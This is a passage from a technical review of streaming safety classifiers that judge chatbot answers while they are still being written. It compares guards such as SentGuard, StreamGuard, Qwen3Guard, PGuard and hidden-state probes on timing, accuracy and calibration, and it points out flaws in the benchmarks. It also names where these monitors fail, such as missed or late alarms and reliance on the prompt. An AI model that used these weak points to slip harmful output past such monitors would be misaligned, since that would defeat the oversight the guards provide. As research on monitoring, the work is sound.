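Some of the contradictions above arise because a prefix stops in the middle of a sentence. Yu and colleagues avoid these cases by training SentGuard only on finished answers and prefixes that end with a full sentence. The guard judges the first two sentences, which contain no harm, and then the complete third one, rather than the fragment "If the spoon stays bright".

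Their dataset, StreamSafe, contains 62,000 full and partial conversations. Some come from a public collection, and others pair safe and unsafe answers to similar requests. The team samples prefixes from all parts of safe answers, but takes more from around the first unsafe sentence in unsafe answers, where the guard most needs to learn to tell safe text from unsafe. Each prefix gets the label "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe", along with a risk level, any category of harm and a description of what the answer is doing, such as refusing.

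SentGuard trains first on finished answers and then on a mixture of finished answers and prefixes, with the prefixes weighted four times as heavily. It writes its labels as text rather than outputting a single number. Its "uncertain" label is much less precise than a probability because it doesn't distinguish a 20% risk from a 70% risk.

Adding prefixes to the training data made SentGuard flag harmful answers much earlier. On one public test set, the share it flagged within two sentences rose from 61% to 89%. Yu and colleagues argue that this isn't merely the effect of a lower threshold, because the share also rose at later sentences, but a lower threshold would raise it there too. The comparison can't rule out a lower threshold because it covers only harmful answers and doesn't show how many safe ones each version flags.

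With sentence labels, a guard is trained to judge complete statements. This helps when a condition or negation comes at the end of a sentence, but not when a retraction comes in the next one, as in the wet-hands example. A very long sentence also delays the judgment, and a list without full stops could delay it further, depending on how the software divides the text.

### Reading the chatbot's hidden states

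The choice of training target is separate from the choice of what the classifier reads. StreamGuard and SentGuard read text, so they can check any chatbot. Other detectors, such as Cunningham and colleagues' probe, read the hidden states that the chatbot computes anyway. According to Kavumba and colleagues, *Kelp* (2025) also reads these states while the chatbot writes, and models how the risk develops over time.

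*NExT-Guard* does not need the token labels described above. It starts from a guard that already works on finished texts and looks for features associated with harm in the guard's hidden states, assuming that these states already reflect risk at each token. However, any bias that the guard acquired from finished texts remains.

Reading hidden states takes very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter guard. Hidden states can also contain evidence that isn't yet in the text, because the chatbot calculates its next-token probabilities from them. In the mushroom example, they might show at the word "bright" whether a warning is likely to follow.

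The disadvantage is that a probe works only with the model it was trained for, so a company that replaces its chatbot has to train a new probe. Even on the chatbot it was trained for, Huang and colleagues' hidden-state probe had a squared error of 0.089, far above the 0.016 of the version that read words. This may be because the probe was a much simpler classifier, not because the hidden states contained less information. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe worked best when it read every layer of the model, and that it performed nearly as well as a separate guard.

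A developer can also combine a probe with a separate guard that reads the text. Cunningham and colleagues run the probe on every answer. Only when its score passes a threshold do they also run the guard and average the two scores. The combination caught more harmful answers than either classifier alone, probably because the two tend to make different mistakes.

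## How early and how accurately do current classifiers decide?

On public test sets, the best streaming guards classify responses almost as accurately as guards that wait for the whole text, and they catch most harmful responses within a sentence or two. The earliest guard is harder to identify because research teams measure earliness in different ways and on texts of very different lengths.

### Measuring how early an alarm comes

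Suppose a harmful answer has ten sentences of 20 tokens each, and annotators mark the third sentence (tokens 41 to 60) as the first unsafe one. The table shows how the usual measures would rate four guards that first raise an alarm at different points.

| First alarm | Share of the answer read | Caught within two sentences? | Alarm inside the marked sentence? | On time, late or missed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
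| Token 10 | 5% | Yes | No | On time |
| Token 50 | 25% | No | Yes | On time |
| Token 90 | 45% | No | No | Late |
| Never | 100%, or left out of the average | No | No | Missed |

Only the last two columns depend on annotators marking where the harm begins. Kavumba and colleagues call an alarm on time if it comes by the end of the marked sentence, late if it comes afterwards, and missed if it never comes.

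The guard that stops at token 10, before the answer contains anything unsafe, does well on most of these measures. It may have predicted the harm correctly, or it may stop every answer. Tests on only harmful answers can't distinguish these cases, so a timing result means little without the streaming false positive rate, which is the share of safe texts that the guard flags at one or more prefixes.

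### The accuracy cost of not waiting

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* puts the streaming version of its guard about two points of F1 (out of 100) below the full-text version on average. On English responses the gap was 1.9 to 2.8 points, depending on model size. On BeaverTails, a large public collection of labelled answers, the streaming version lost less than 2 points at every size. On XSTest, where many harmless responses share words with harmful requests, it lost 4 to 5 points. The larger loss is what one would expect if the guard reacts to alarming words before it has read their context. But missing text may not explain the whole gap, since the two versions also work differently.

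In October 2026, Wei and colleagues published a more direct comparison. They scored each guard twice on the same responses, once by its verdict at the last token and once by whether it flagged any prefix. The responses were written by the chatbot Qwen3-8B to prompts from two collections, S-Eval and WildGuard. Each guard was further trained on examples from the collection it was tested on. SIREN, like ADTGuard, reads the chatbot's hidden states.

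| Guard | S-Eval, last token (F1) | S-Eval, any prefix (F1) | WildGuard, last token (F1) | WildGuard, any prefix (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADTGuard | 93.7 | 93.6 | 83.9 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 93.4 | 92.8 | 84.6 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3Guard, full text | 93.4 | 88.1 | 85.9 | 79.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 92.4 | 85.5 | 84.2 | 74.3 |
| SentGuard | 92.5 | 82.9 | 85.5 | 74.9 |
| SIREN | 92.2 | 79.8 | 78.9 | 55.9 |

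On the finished S-Eval responses, all six guards scored within 2 points of each other. When an alarm at any prefix counted, their scores spanned 14 points. A guard's score on finished text is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on unfinished text. SentGuard's score dropped partly because the test checked it every ten tokens, whereas its developers trained it on prefixes that end with a full sentence.

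ADTGuard scored slightly higher on the WildGuard prompts when a flag on any prefix counted. This can happen because a guard sometimes flags a harmful response midway and then lowers its score by the end. The any-prefix rule keeps the earlier flag, so it catches more harmful responses but also wrongly flags more safe ones.

The training target seems to matter a great deal. When Wei and colleagues trained ADTGuard only on copies of the final label, it flagged 137 of the 467 safe S-Eval responses at some point and missed 10 of the 533 harmful ones. When the targets instead shifted gradually towards the guard's own estimate of where the risk arose, it flagged 38 safe responses and missed 31 harmful ones. A company mainly concerned with missed harm might still prefer the first version.

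Wei and colleagues point out that the any-prefix score doesn't measure how early a guard flags a harmful response. A guard that flags every harmful response only at the last token would get the same score as one that flags them all in the first sentence.

### On time, late or never

To test the timing of Qwen3Guard's streaming version, the Qwen team asked annotators to mark the earliest unsafe or controversial sentence in each response. The team used sentences because annotators often disagreed about the exact token. After the team discarded responses with inconsistent annotations, 813 harmful responses remained. The classifier's first alarm fell inside the marked sentence in 86.0% of them.

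Kavumba and colleagues later used the same 813 responses to compare that guard with their own, StreamGuard. They measured false positives on a different dataset, the safe responses in XSTest.

| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | Safe XSTest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8 billion parameters | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, 1 billion | 92.9% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 6.3% |
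| Qwen3Guard streaming, 8 billion | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3Guard streaming, 0.6 billion | 88.3% | 2.1% | 9.6% | 7.1% |

The larger StreamGuard flagged about 753 responses on time, flagged 20 late and never flagged 40. The larger guards flagged fewer safe responses than the smaller ones but were hardly any earlier.

StreamGuard outperforms Qwen3Guard because it misses fewer harmful responses, not because it flags them earlier. Of the responses that each 8-billion-parameter guard caught, both flagged 97% to 98% on time. This is a little surprising, because StreamGuard was trained to forecast harm and Qwen3Guard to detect harm that is already there.

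The test gives a guard almost no chance to predict harm before the marked sentence, because that sentence is the first one in 91% of the responses. A guard that flagged every text at once would be on time in 100% of cases, and its alarm would fall inside the marked sentence in 91%. The false positive rates show that these guards don't flag everything, but the difference between 4.5% and 4.6% is too small to rank them. Judging by percentages that other teams report, XSTest has fewer than 400 safe responses, so the difference amounts to less than one response.

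Late alarms are also rare in Anthropic's work. Sharma and colleagues found that their Constitutional Classifiers stopped 1.17% of attempts too late. This doesn't show that Anthropic's guard is faster than StreamGuard, because StreamGuard's 2.5% is a share of harmful responses rather than of attempts.

### What "18% of the response" means

Li and colleagues trained a guard, the Streaming Content Monitor, on labelled nouns, verbs and adjectives. On average, it stopped harmful responses 18% of the way through. It stopped about half of them within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%.

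The monitor's accuracy was high. Li and colleagues measured it by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and safe responses. They compared the monitor with ordinary full-text classifiers they had trained on the same collection, FineHarm, and also tested those classifiers on prefixes.

| Model size | Full-text classifier, finished response | Full-text classifier, prefixes | Streaming Content Monitor, prefixes |
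|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
| 7 billion | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

The larger the full-text classifier, the worse it judged prefixes. The smallest wrongly flagged 12% of the safe responses, while the largest wrongly flagged 37% and caught 98% of the harmful ones. A rule that flagged every answer to a harmful prompt would do about as well on FineHarm, wrongly flagging 37% of the safe responses and catching 99% of the harmful ones. The largest classifier may therefore have been judging little more than the request, or an opening that repeated the request. The Streaming Content Monitor of the same size wrongly flagged only 2% of the safe responses and still caught 97% of the harmful ones, so it must have learned to tell a refusal from a harmful answer to the same kind of prompt.

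Raising the monitor's limit from one harmful token to ten increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

These scores don't carry over to other texts. *PGuard* (2026), which introduced a new guard from Alibaba, retested the 7-billion-parameter monitor. The monitor's F1 was 97.3 on FineHarm but 59.0 on XSTest, and it averaged 78.2 over eight collections. The full-text Qwen3Guard scored 97.2 on FineHarm, which suggests that FineHarm is a fairly easy test.

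PGuard reads the hidden states of the chatbot it protects. Of the harmful responses it detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first 10% of the text. This figure excludes harmful responses it missed. If a guard detected 85% of all harmful responses and flagged 86.3% of those within the first 10% of the text, it would have caught about 73% of all harmful responses by that point.

PGuard's best version, which keeps a running memory of the response, averaged an F1 of 86.0 on responses, compared with 83.0 for the streaming version of Qwen3Guard and 86.6 for the full-text version. A PGuard version built on the same chatbot that judged each position separately reached 79.5. The PGuard versions flagged between 2.3% and 2.8% of responses in ordinary harmless conversations. PGuard scored every token in the timing test but only every tenth token in the accuracy tests, so the timing and accuracy results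 come from slightly different settings.

A percentage also doesn't show how many words a user could have read. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 415 words, so 18% is roughly 75 words, enough for several steps of a dangerous recipe. In a 40-word response, 18% would be about seven words.

### Harm caught within two sentences

Yu and colleagues instead measure earliness in sentences. Their guard, SentGuard, caught 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe ones at some point. Both figures are averages over five test sets, which differ considerably.

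| Test set | Caught in the first sentence | Within two sentences | Within six sentences | Safe responses flagged at any point | Share of tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 96.4% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 100% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| WildGuardTest | 83.5% | 88.7% | 94.4% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| BeaverTails | 76.3% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 7.9% | 26.7% |
| StreamSafe | 54.6% | 89.8% | 99.8% | about 4.8% | 9.0% |

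(The false positive rate for StreamSafe is calculated from the average and the other four rates.)

Safe-RLHF was the easiest set for catching harm, but it also had the most false alarms. SentGuard flagged about one safe response in seven there, so its 98.3% detection rate partly reflects a tendency to flag any response in that set.

The share of text SentGuard read, shown in the last column, varies mainly because the responses differ in length. The share is almost six times as large on BeaverTails as on WildGuardTest. Yu and colleagues also report how many tokens the early stops saved, and one can estimate from the two figures that harmful responses average about 90 tokens on BeaverTails and 470 on WildGuardTest. SentGuard therefore read around 23 tokens of a typical response on BeaverTails, 22 on WildGuardTest, and between 16 and 21 on the other three sets.

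Other guards did worse on the same five sets. By the same averages, the streaming Qwen3Guard caught 70% of harmful responses within two sentences and flagged 9% of safe ones. WildGuard, a full-text guard, caught 80% but flagged 22%. But on finished responses, SentGuard's average F1 of 88.7 was close to the full-text Qwen3Guard's 88.5 and WildGuard's 88.3.

Much of SentGuard's advantage on unfinished text comes from training on prefixes. On WildGuardTest, a version trained only on finished responses caught 53.9% of harmful responses within the first sentence, while a version also trained on prefixes caught 83.5%. Training on prefixes also moved the average alarm from about the ninth sentence to between the second and third. The effect on false alarms is unknown.

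### Are the probabilities right after ten tokens?

Most of these guards give a yes-or-no answer, or a score that nobody has checked against how often such texts end up harmful. ProbGuard is the main exception. Huang and colleagues tested its forecasts against the share of 16 sampled continuations that ended up harmful, for all nine combinations of three prompt collections and three chatbots that wrote the responses.

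After ten tokens, its Brier score averaged 0.029 over the nine combinations. The square root of that gives a typical error of about 0.17, so a forecast of 0.5 might belong to a prefix with a measured risk of 0.33 or 0.67. The best combination had a typical error of 0.07 and the worst 0.26. Some of this error is sampling noise in the measured risk.

Huang and colleagues also report the expected calibration error. They sort the forecasts into ten bands (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), find the gap between the average forecast and the average measured risk in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more forecasts. ProbGuard's gap averaged 0.04 and ranged from 0.01 to 0.10. This is smaller than the typical error for a single prefix because forecasts that are too high offset those that are too low within the same band.

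Low Brier scores are easier to achieve with some chatbots than others. ProbGuard's best result, 0.004, was for a Gemma 2 chatbot. On the same responses, the streaming Qwen3Guard scored 0.010, although its developers hadn't trained it to forecast. This is probably because Gemma seldom continued harmfully, so any guard that gave low harm scores would do well. With a Qwen3 chatbot and the same prompts, the difference was much larger (0.014 for ProbGuard and 0.115 for Qwen3Guard).

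ProbGuard's forecasts improved only slightly with longer prefixes, from a Brier score of 0.017 after five tokens to 0.016 after twenty. The score measures only how well the guard estimates the risk at each prefix, so tokens 6 to 20 may still contain information about the ending.

ProbGuard can use the same forecasts to stop an answer. Huang and colleagues used six methods to try to trick a chatbot into answering 200 harmful prompts, 100 each from the AdvBench and HarmBench collections. With no guard, 54% of the attempts succeeded on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. When ProbGuard could stop the answer after ten tokens, fewer than 1% succeeded on either. But a guard that stopped every answer would have reduced both rates to 0%, and the test included no harmless prompts, so it didn't measure how often ProbGuard would stop an answer it should allow.

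ProbGuard's training prompts were all harmful, and the prompts for the calibration tests came from the same three collections. The good calibration is therefore evidence about responses to dangerous requests, where the main uncertainty is whether the chatbot will refuse, but provides little evidence about ordinary questions, where a forecast of 0.3 could be far too high.

### When the chatbot reasons before it answers

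Many recent chatbots work through a request in a long reasoning trace before answering. These traces are harder to judge because they are informal and loosely structured.

Reasoning traces seem to delay the detection of harmful content more than they prevent it. The Qwen team tested its streaming guard on 569 harmful samples that included a reasoning trace, and the guard detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of them. On a separate set of labelled traces and answers, the streaming guards were about as accurate as the full-text guards, with F1 scores of 81.6 to 85.4 compared with 83.6 to 84.0.

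StreamSafe, the collection by Yu and colleagues, also combines traces with answers. The table adds two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had no special training for the task. Both have since had stronger successors.

| Guard | Caught in the first sentence | Within two sentences | Within six sentences | Safe responses flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 54.6% | 89.8% | 99.8% | about 4.8% |
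| Llama Guard 3 | 41.9% | 74.8% | 87.7% | 59.4% |
| WildGuard | 48.5% | 61.5% | 93.1% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3Guard, full text | 35.2% | 52.0% | 95.4% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming | 25.7% | 36.9% | 90.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.1% | 31.1% | 88.8% | 7.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 25.4% | 30.8% | 77.9% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.1% | 19.5% | 77.0% | 9.8% |

Three full-text guards flagged 45% or more of the safe responses. GPT-5.5 wasn't trained on prefixes either, but it flagged only 7.4%, apparently because it required more evidence before flagging a response. It flagged less than a third of the harmful responses within two sentences and most of the rest within the next four. On Safe-RLHF, however, where the responses are shorter, it flagged 29% of the safe ones.

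SentGuard had an advantage in this test because its training data came from the same collection. Even so, it caught only about half of the harmful responses in the first sentence. Training on prefixes raised that share only from 49.9% to 54.6%, whereas the share caught within two sentences rose from 66.9% to 89.8%. Using a larger model didn't help either, as Yu and colleagues trained versions with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters and all of them caught 54% to 55% in the first sentence. The simplest explanation is that the first sentence of a trace often contains no sign of what will follow, in which case no guard that reads only the text could do much better. But the versions were also trained on the same data, so they could all have learned to miss the same signs.

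A guard that correctly flags a chatbot's reasoning as unsafe can still be wrong about the answer, because the chatbot may plan something harmful and then refuse. Chan, Yong and Bach (*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, 2025) tried to predict the safety of the final answer from the reasoning. They compared a linear probe on the chatbot's hidden states with people and several kinds of classifier that read the reasoning trace. The probe predicted the answer's safety better than any of them, and could do so before the reasoning was complete. This was partly because some traces looked safe before an unsafe answer, or unsafe before a safe one, and reading more of such a trace can make a prediction worse.

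### Results that cannot be compared

The same guard can get very different scores on test sets with the same name. The full-text Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters has an F1 of 70.5 on Safe-RLHF in its technical report, 90.9 in *PGuard* and 93.2 in the tests by Yu and colleagues. The teams probably selected different responses or converted the original labels differently. Comparisons are safest when one team tested the guards on the same responses with the same rule for counting alarms. The table lists pairs of results from this section that look comparable but aren't.

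| Results | Why they can't be compared | Closest fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor reads 18% of a response; SentGuard reads 5% to 27% | The share depends on the length of the responses | None yet; it would need token counts on the same responses |
| Streaming Content Monitor has a macro F1 of 97.5; StreamGuard has an F1 of 81.9 | The first includes a score for safe responses and comes from the monitor's own collection; the second comes from six public collections | The monitor's 78.2 and streaming Qwen3Guard's 83.0 on the same eight collections |
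| Qwen3Guard's alarm falls in the marked sentence in 86.0% of cases; StreamGuard is on time in 92.6% | "On time" also counts alarms before the marked sentence | 89.9% and 92.6%, both on time |
| StreamGuard flags 4.5% of safe responses; SentGuard flags 7.4% | The first is for XSTest alone; the second is an average over five sets | 4.5% and 4.6% on XSTest, though StreamGuard needs two unsafe tokens in a row and SentGuard one unsafe sentence |
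| PGuard flags 86.3% within the first tenth of the text; the Streaming Content Monitor flags about half | PGuard's figure leaves out the harmful responses it missed, and the texts differ | None yet |
| StreamGuard is late for 2.5%; Anthropic's guard is too late for 1.17% | The first is a share of harmful responses; the second is a share of attempts | None yet |
| ADTGuard has an any-prefix F1 of 93.6; SentGuard catches 90.5% within two sentences | The first shows whether an alarm came, not when | 93.6 and 82.9, both any-prefix F1 on S-Eval, with SentGuard checked every ten tokens |
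| ProbGuard has a Brier score of 0.014; other guards have F1 scores | The first measures errors in a probability; F1 measures errors in yes-or-no labels | ProbGuard's 0.014 and streaming Qwen3Guard's 0.115 on the same prefixes |
| Qwen3Guard detects 66.8% of unsafe reasoning within 128 tokens; SentGuard detects 89.8% within two sentences | The units and the texts both differ | 36.9% and 89.8% within two sentences on StreamSafe |

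## What do the existing tests leave out?

Two guards tested on the same responses under the same rule can both score well without predicting anything. They may detect harm already present in the text, or judge the user's request rather than the response. Most public test sets contain few texts on which these shortcuts fail.

### Harm in the first sentence

Kavumba and colleagues ran their timing test on the Qwen team's 813 harmful responses, 91% of which are unsafe from the first sentence. The test can show whether a guard predicts harm a sentence or more ahead only on the remaining 73 or so, which begin with a safe sentence.

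StreamGuard flagged about 22 more of the 813 responses on time than the streaming version of Qwen3Guard. Without separate results for the 73, we can't tell whether StreamGuard predicted harm in those 22 or just recognised unsafe first sentences that Qwen3Guard missed. A guard can also predict harm partway through a sentence, but the test scores an alarm at the first word the same as one at the full stop.

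Harm may start early in other collections too. Li and colleagues found that harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the harmful responses in FineHarm, and concluded that a guard is unlikely to learn their position as a shortcut. But with an even spread, most responses could still contain harm near the start. These responses average 21 sentences, of which 46% are harmful. If the harmful sentences fell at random, at least one of the first three would be harmful in about 84% of responses. This is a rough estimate, because real harmful sentences probably cluster.

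Mishra and colleagues tested five classifiers on the first 10% of each response, then the first 20%, and so on. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing would score about 0.04 on their data. With 30% of the response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their full-response scores. Four had made most of that gain by 10%.

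In the paper's example, one chatbot opens with "I can't help", while another says "Sure!" and explains how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. "Sure!" is harmless on its own, so a guard that flags it is predicting what follows, but the prediction is easy. Success on such openings is little evidence that a guard can predict harm in answers that change direction later.

### How much the prompt gives away

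A guard can also do well by judging the prompt. FineHarm's authors publish the counts needed to work out how well.

| | Harmful response | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 12,677 | 6,091 |
| Harmless prompt | 160 | 10,154 |

A simple rule could label responses before the chatbot has written a word, by calling every response to a harmful prompt harmful and every other response safe. It would be right for 12,677 + 10,154 = 22,831 of the 29,082 responses, or 78.5%, compared with 55.9% for calling every response safe.

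The rule's macro F1 is about 78 out of 100, and Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor scored 97.5, about 19 points higher. That gain is better evidence of the monitor's ability to judge an unfinished response than the score itself. A real guard would do somewhat worse than the rule because it would have to classify the prompts itself instead of using the collection's labels.

The same rule would be right for only 50.5% of Mishra and colleagues' 41,944 pairs, because chatbots gave safe answers to most of the prompts labelled malicious. Researchers therefore need to calculate this baseline separately for each collection.

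Mishra and colleagues also trained five classifiers on prompts with full responses, then tested them with and without the response. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve.

| Classifier | Prompt only | Prompt and full response |
|---|---|---|
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 |

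For the first four classifiers, the prompt alone provided about 50% to 70% of the improvement over guessing. Llama Guard 3 barely did better than guessing from the prompt alone, but it was the best classifier once it had the response. A classifier trained only on prompts might do better without the response than any of these did, but the researchers didn't train one.

They also didn't test the response alone. No study seems to compare all three inputs (the prompt, the response, and both together) on unfinished responses. It's reasonable to give a guard the prompt, since a guard in a real chatbot usually has access to it. But a test of early prediction should show how much the words the chatbot has written so far contribute to the guard's prediction.

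### Filters that remove late reversals

Some datasets exclude the texts on which early judgments are most likely to fail. To build FineHarm, Li and colleagues started with 29,564 safe responses and discarded any in which a language model had labelled a sentence harmful. The finished dataset contains 16,245 safe responses, 45% fewer, and they describe no other filter that would explain the drop.

The filter probably removed many labelling mistakes. But it would also remove a safe answer that gives dangerous advice and then retracts it, or one that quotes a hateful sentence to reject it, if the model labelled the advice or the quotation harmful. The test set comes from the same filtered collection, so the monitor's low false positive rate on it is little evidence of how the monitor handles such answers.

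The Wikipedia conversations used to study personal attacks have a similar gap. According to Kim and colleagues, the people who collected these conversations left out any that had rude or insulting comments before the final turn. The collection is therefore unlikely to include arguments that become heated and then calm down, so Kim and colleagues concentrated on Reddit.

Guards trained on FineHarm may also learn to recognise one model's writing style instead of harm. To get more harmful examples, Li and colleagues had an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 answer prompts. This raised the number of harmful responses from 8,338 to 14,064 before filtering, so that model wrote about 41% of the harmful responses and none of the safe ones. A guard could learn to recognise its style, perhaps from the first sentence, and raise alarms that are early and accurate on FineHarm but not on text from other chatbots.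 Nobody has shown that the monitor does this, but it would be consistent with the monitor's much weaker results on other collections.

### Guards and judges that share mistakes

Testing is circular when the same judge, or a closely related one, supplies both the training and test labels. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of texts, for example by treating harmless advice about medicines as dangerous. One guard is trained on this judge's labels and reproduces all its mistakes. Another guard also mislabels 10% of texts, but its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's.

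| | Accuracy against correct labels | Accuracy against the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Guard that copies the judge | 90% | 100% |
| Guard with unrelated mistakes | 90% | 82% |

The two guards are equally good, but their test scores differ by 18 points. The second guard agrees with the judge on 82% of texts, made up of the 81% that both get right and the 1% that both get wrong.

The timing test that Kavumba and colleagues used is partly circular. Two of the four models that wrote StreamGuard's training continuations belong to the Qwen family, Qwen3Guard scored all the continuations, and Qwen3Guard's developers built the test. This overlap could raise the scores of both StreamGuard and its main competitor, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, so the comparison between them is probably more reliable than either score on its own.

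Human labels and multiple judges reduce the problem. People marked the first unsafe sentence in the timing test, and Kavumba and colleagues also used public test sets from other teams. Li and colleagues labelled their new responses by a vote of three moderation services, so one service's quirks matter less. Mishra and colleagues used a Gemini model to label both their training and test data, but its labels matched those of two human annotators on 95.4% and 92.6% of the pairs the annotators checked, at least as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

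However, most of those pairs were safe, which makes high agreement easier, and everyone judged finished responses. Automated judges trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes. Researchers could check for this by retraining a guard on labels from an unrelated judge and seeing whether it still beats its competitors.

### What a final alarm hides

Most tests of streaming guards count a text as flagged once the guard raises any alarm, which is realistic if the alarm stops the text. But these tests can't distinguish a guard that would have lowered its score after a retraction from one that wouldn't have.

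Tran and colleagues address this with a measure called forecast recovery, which they use in their tests on conversations. They count the civil conversations in which a model predicts an attack at some point but not in its last forecast. They subtract the conversations in which the model makes the same change but an attack follows, then divide the difference by the total number of conversations. The table shows three of their 13 models, and its last column is calculated from the others.

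| Model | Alarm withdrawn, stayed civil | Alarm withdrawn, attack followed | Recovery | Accuracy if any alarm counts | Accuracy of the last forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | 8.4% | 6.6% | +1.8 | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.1% | 5.2% | +2.9 | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| CRAFT | 12.0% | 7.1% | +4.9 | 62.8% | 67.7% |

The recovery score is the accuracy a model would gain if only its last forecast counted. It was positive for all 13 models, so each was less accurate under the any-alarm rule than it would have been on its last forecast alone.

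A high recovery score doesn't necessarily mean that a model is good at revising. CRAFT has the highest score of the three, but it also raised false alarms in 55.5% of civil conversations, so it had more to withdraw. It withdrew about 43% of its false alarms by the end, compared with 49% for Gemma2.

### Counting revisions

Researchers who study programs that interpret language as it arrives, a field called incremental language processing, have more detailed measures. *Incremental Processing in the Age of Non-Incremental Encoders* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2020) adapted three of them to classifiers that give a text one label and can change it after every word. The same measures work for a guard that checks every sentence. Here are invented scores for a forum post, with 0.5 as the threshold.

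| Sentence | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. So you have a wasps' nest in the shed. | 0.1 | Safe |
| 2. Pour petrol into it after dark. | 0.8 | Unsafe |
| 3. The fumes kill them within minutes. | 0.9 | Unsafe |
| 4. That is what my uncle did. | 0.7 | Unsafe |
| 5. He spent a month in hospital with burns. | 0.3 | Safe |
| 6. It did get rid of the wasps. | 0.6 | Unsafe |
| 7. Please call pest control instead. | 0.1 | Safe |
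| 8. They can usually come the same day. | 0.1 | Safe |

Edit overhead is the share of edits that were unnecessary. The first label counts as one necessary edit, and every later change counts as unnecessary. The label changes four times, at sentences 2, 5, 6 and 7, so four of the five edits were unnecessary and the edit overhead is 0.8.

Correction time measures how long the label takes to settle, from 0 (at once) to 1 (at the last step). The label last changes at sentence 7, six of a possible seven steps after the first label, so the correction time is 6/7, or 0.86.

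Relative correctness is the share of labels that match the guard's own final label. Four of the eight labels are "safe", so relative correctness is 0.5.

Now suppose another guard flags sentence 2 and never withdraws the alarm. Under the any-alarm rule, both guards make the same mistake.

| | Guard that revises | Guard that never withdraws the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Edit overhead | 0.80 | 0.50 |
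| Correction time | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Relative correctness | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Final label | Safe (correct) | Unsafe (wrong) |

The guard that never withdraws the alarm scores better on all three measures, even though it mislabels the finished text. These measures describe stability, so researchers should report them with the accuracy of the final label.

Some changes of label are also justified. Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2023), in *The Road to Quality is Paved with Good Revisions*, distinguish effective revisions, which correct a mistake, from defective ones, which introduce one. Judged by the final label, the change to "unsafe" at sentence 2 is defective, even though the post does give dangerous advice at that point. Madureira and colleagues point out that it is somewhat unfair to expect a model to give the final label before it has read the words that justify it. It would be fairer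 to compare the model's label for each prefix with the correct label for that prefix, but such labels are usually unavailable.

### Models that can revise and models that cannot

Some language models read a whole sentence at once and use the words on both sides to interpret each word. On unfinished text, such a model has to be rerun on all the text so far whenever a new word arrives. Recurrent models instead keep a running summary and update it with each word, which is faster. A recurrent model can't change the labels it has already given to individual words, but if the task is to give the whole text one label, both kinds of model can change that label at every step.

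Madureira and Schlangen tested five models on ten English data sets, including some for classifying reviews as positive or negative. BERT, which reads in both directions, was generally the most accurate on full sentences but revised its word labels most often. Labels for whole sentences were less stable than labels for individual words, as expected when the label depends on the entire sentence.

They also had GPT-2 complete each unfinished sentence before the classifier labelled it. This helped with some word-labelling tasks but made the labels for whole sentences less stable. GPT-2's endings had almost nothing in common with the real ones. Current models write much better continuations, but the result is a reason to test whether predicted endings help a guard.

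Models changed their labels more often when their final answer was wrong. So in principle, frequent label changes could be a sign that a guard's verdict is unreliable. However, Madureira and Schlangen's first attempts to build a classifier on this pattern failed.

*Towards Incremental Transformers* (Kahardipraja, Madureira and Schlangen, 2021) compared restarting a standard model with using a recurrent model trained to use only earlier words. The recurrent model processed about 11 sentences a second, compared with 0.8 for the restarted model, and its whole-sentence labels were more stable. On finished text, it was less accurate in one test of telling positive from negative sentences (80% compared with 86%), but about as accurate in another of telling pros from cons.

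A model can also learn when a restart is worthwhile. *TAPIR* (Kahardipraja, Madureira and Schlangen, 2023) combined a fast recurrent model with a slower one that rereads the text when a controller triggers it. This was about 4.5 times as fast as restarting at every word, but lost roughly 1 to 4 points of accuracy or F1 on full sentences. Madureira and colleagues analysed the revisions made by one version and found that 75% to 87% improved the labels and 8% to 17% made them worse. They also found that when a standard model restarted at every word, only 8% to 21% of the restarts changed any earlier label.

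These experiments measure labels and leave out the model's internal representation of each word. In *When Only Time Will Tell*, Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024) studied these representations in garden-path sentences such as "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention". At first, the professor seems to notice the grant itself. Adding "that" after "noticed" rules out this misreading. Once BERT had read one word past "gained", its representation of "noticed" was almost the same as in the version with "that". GPT-2 can't make this correction because it never updates its representation of a word after reading later ones.

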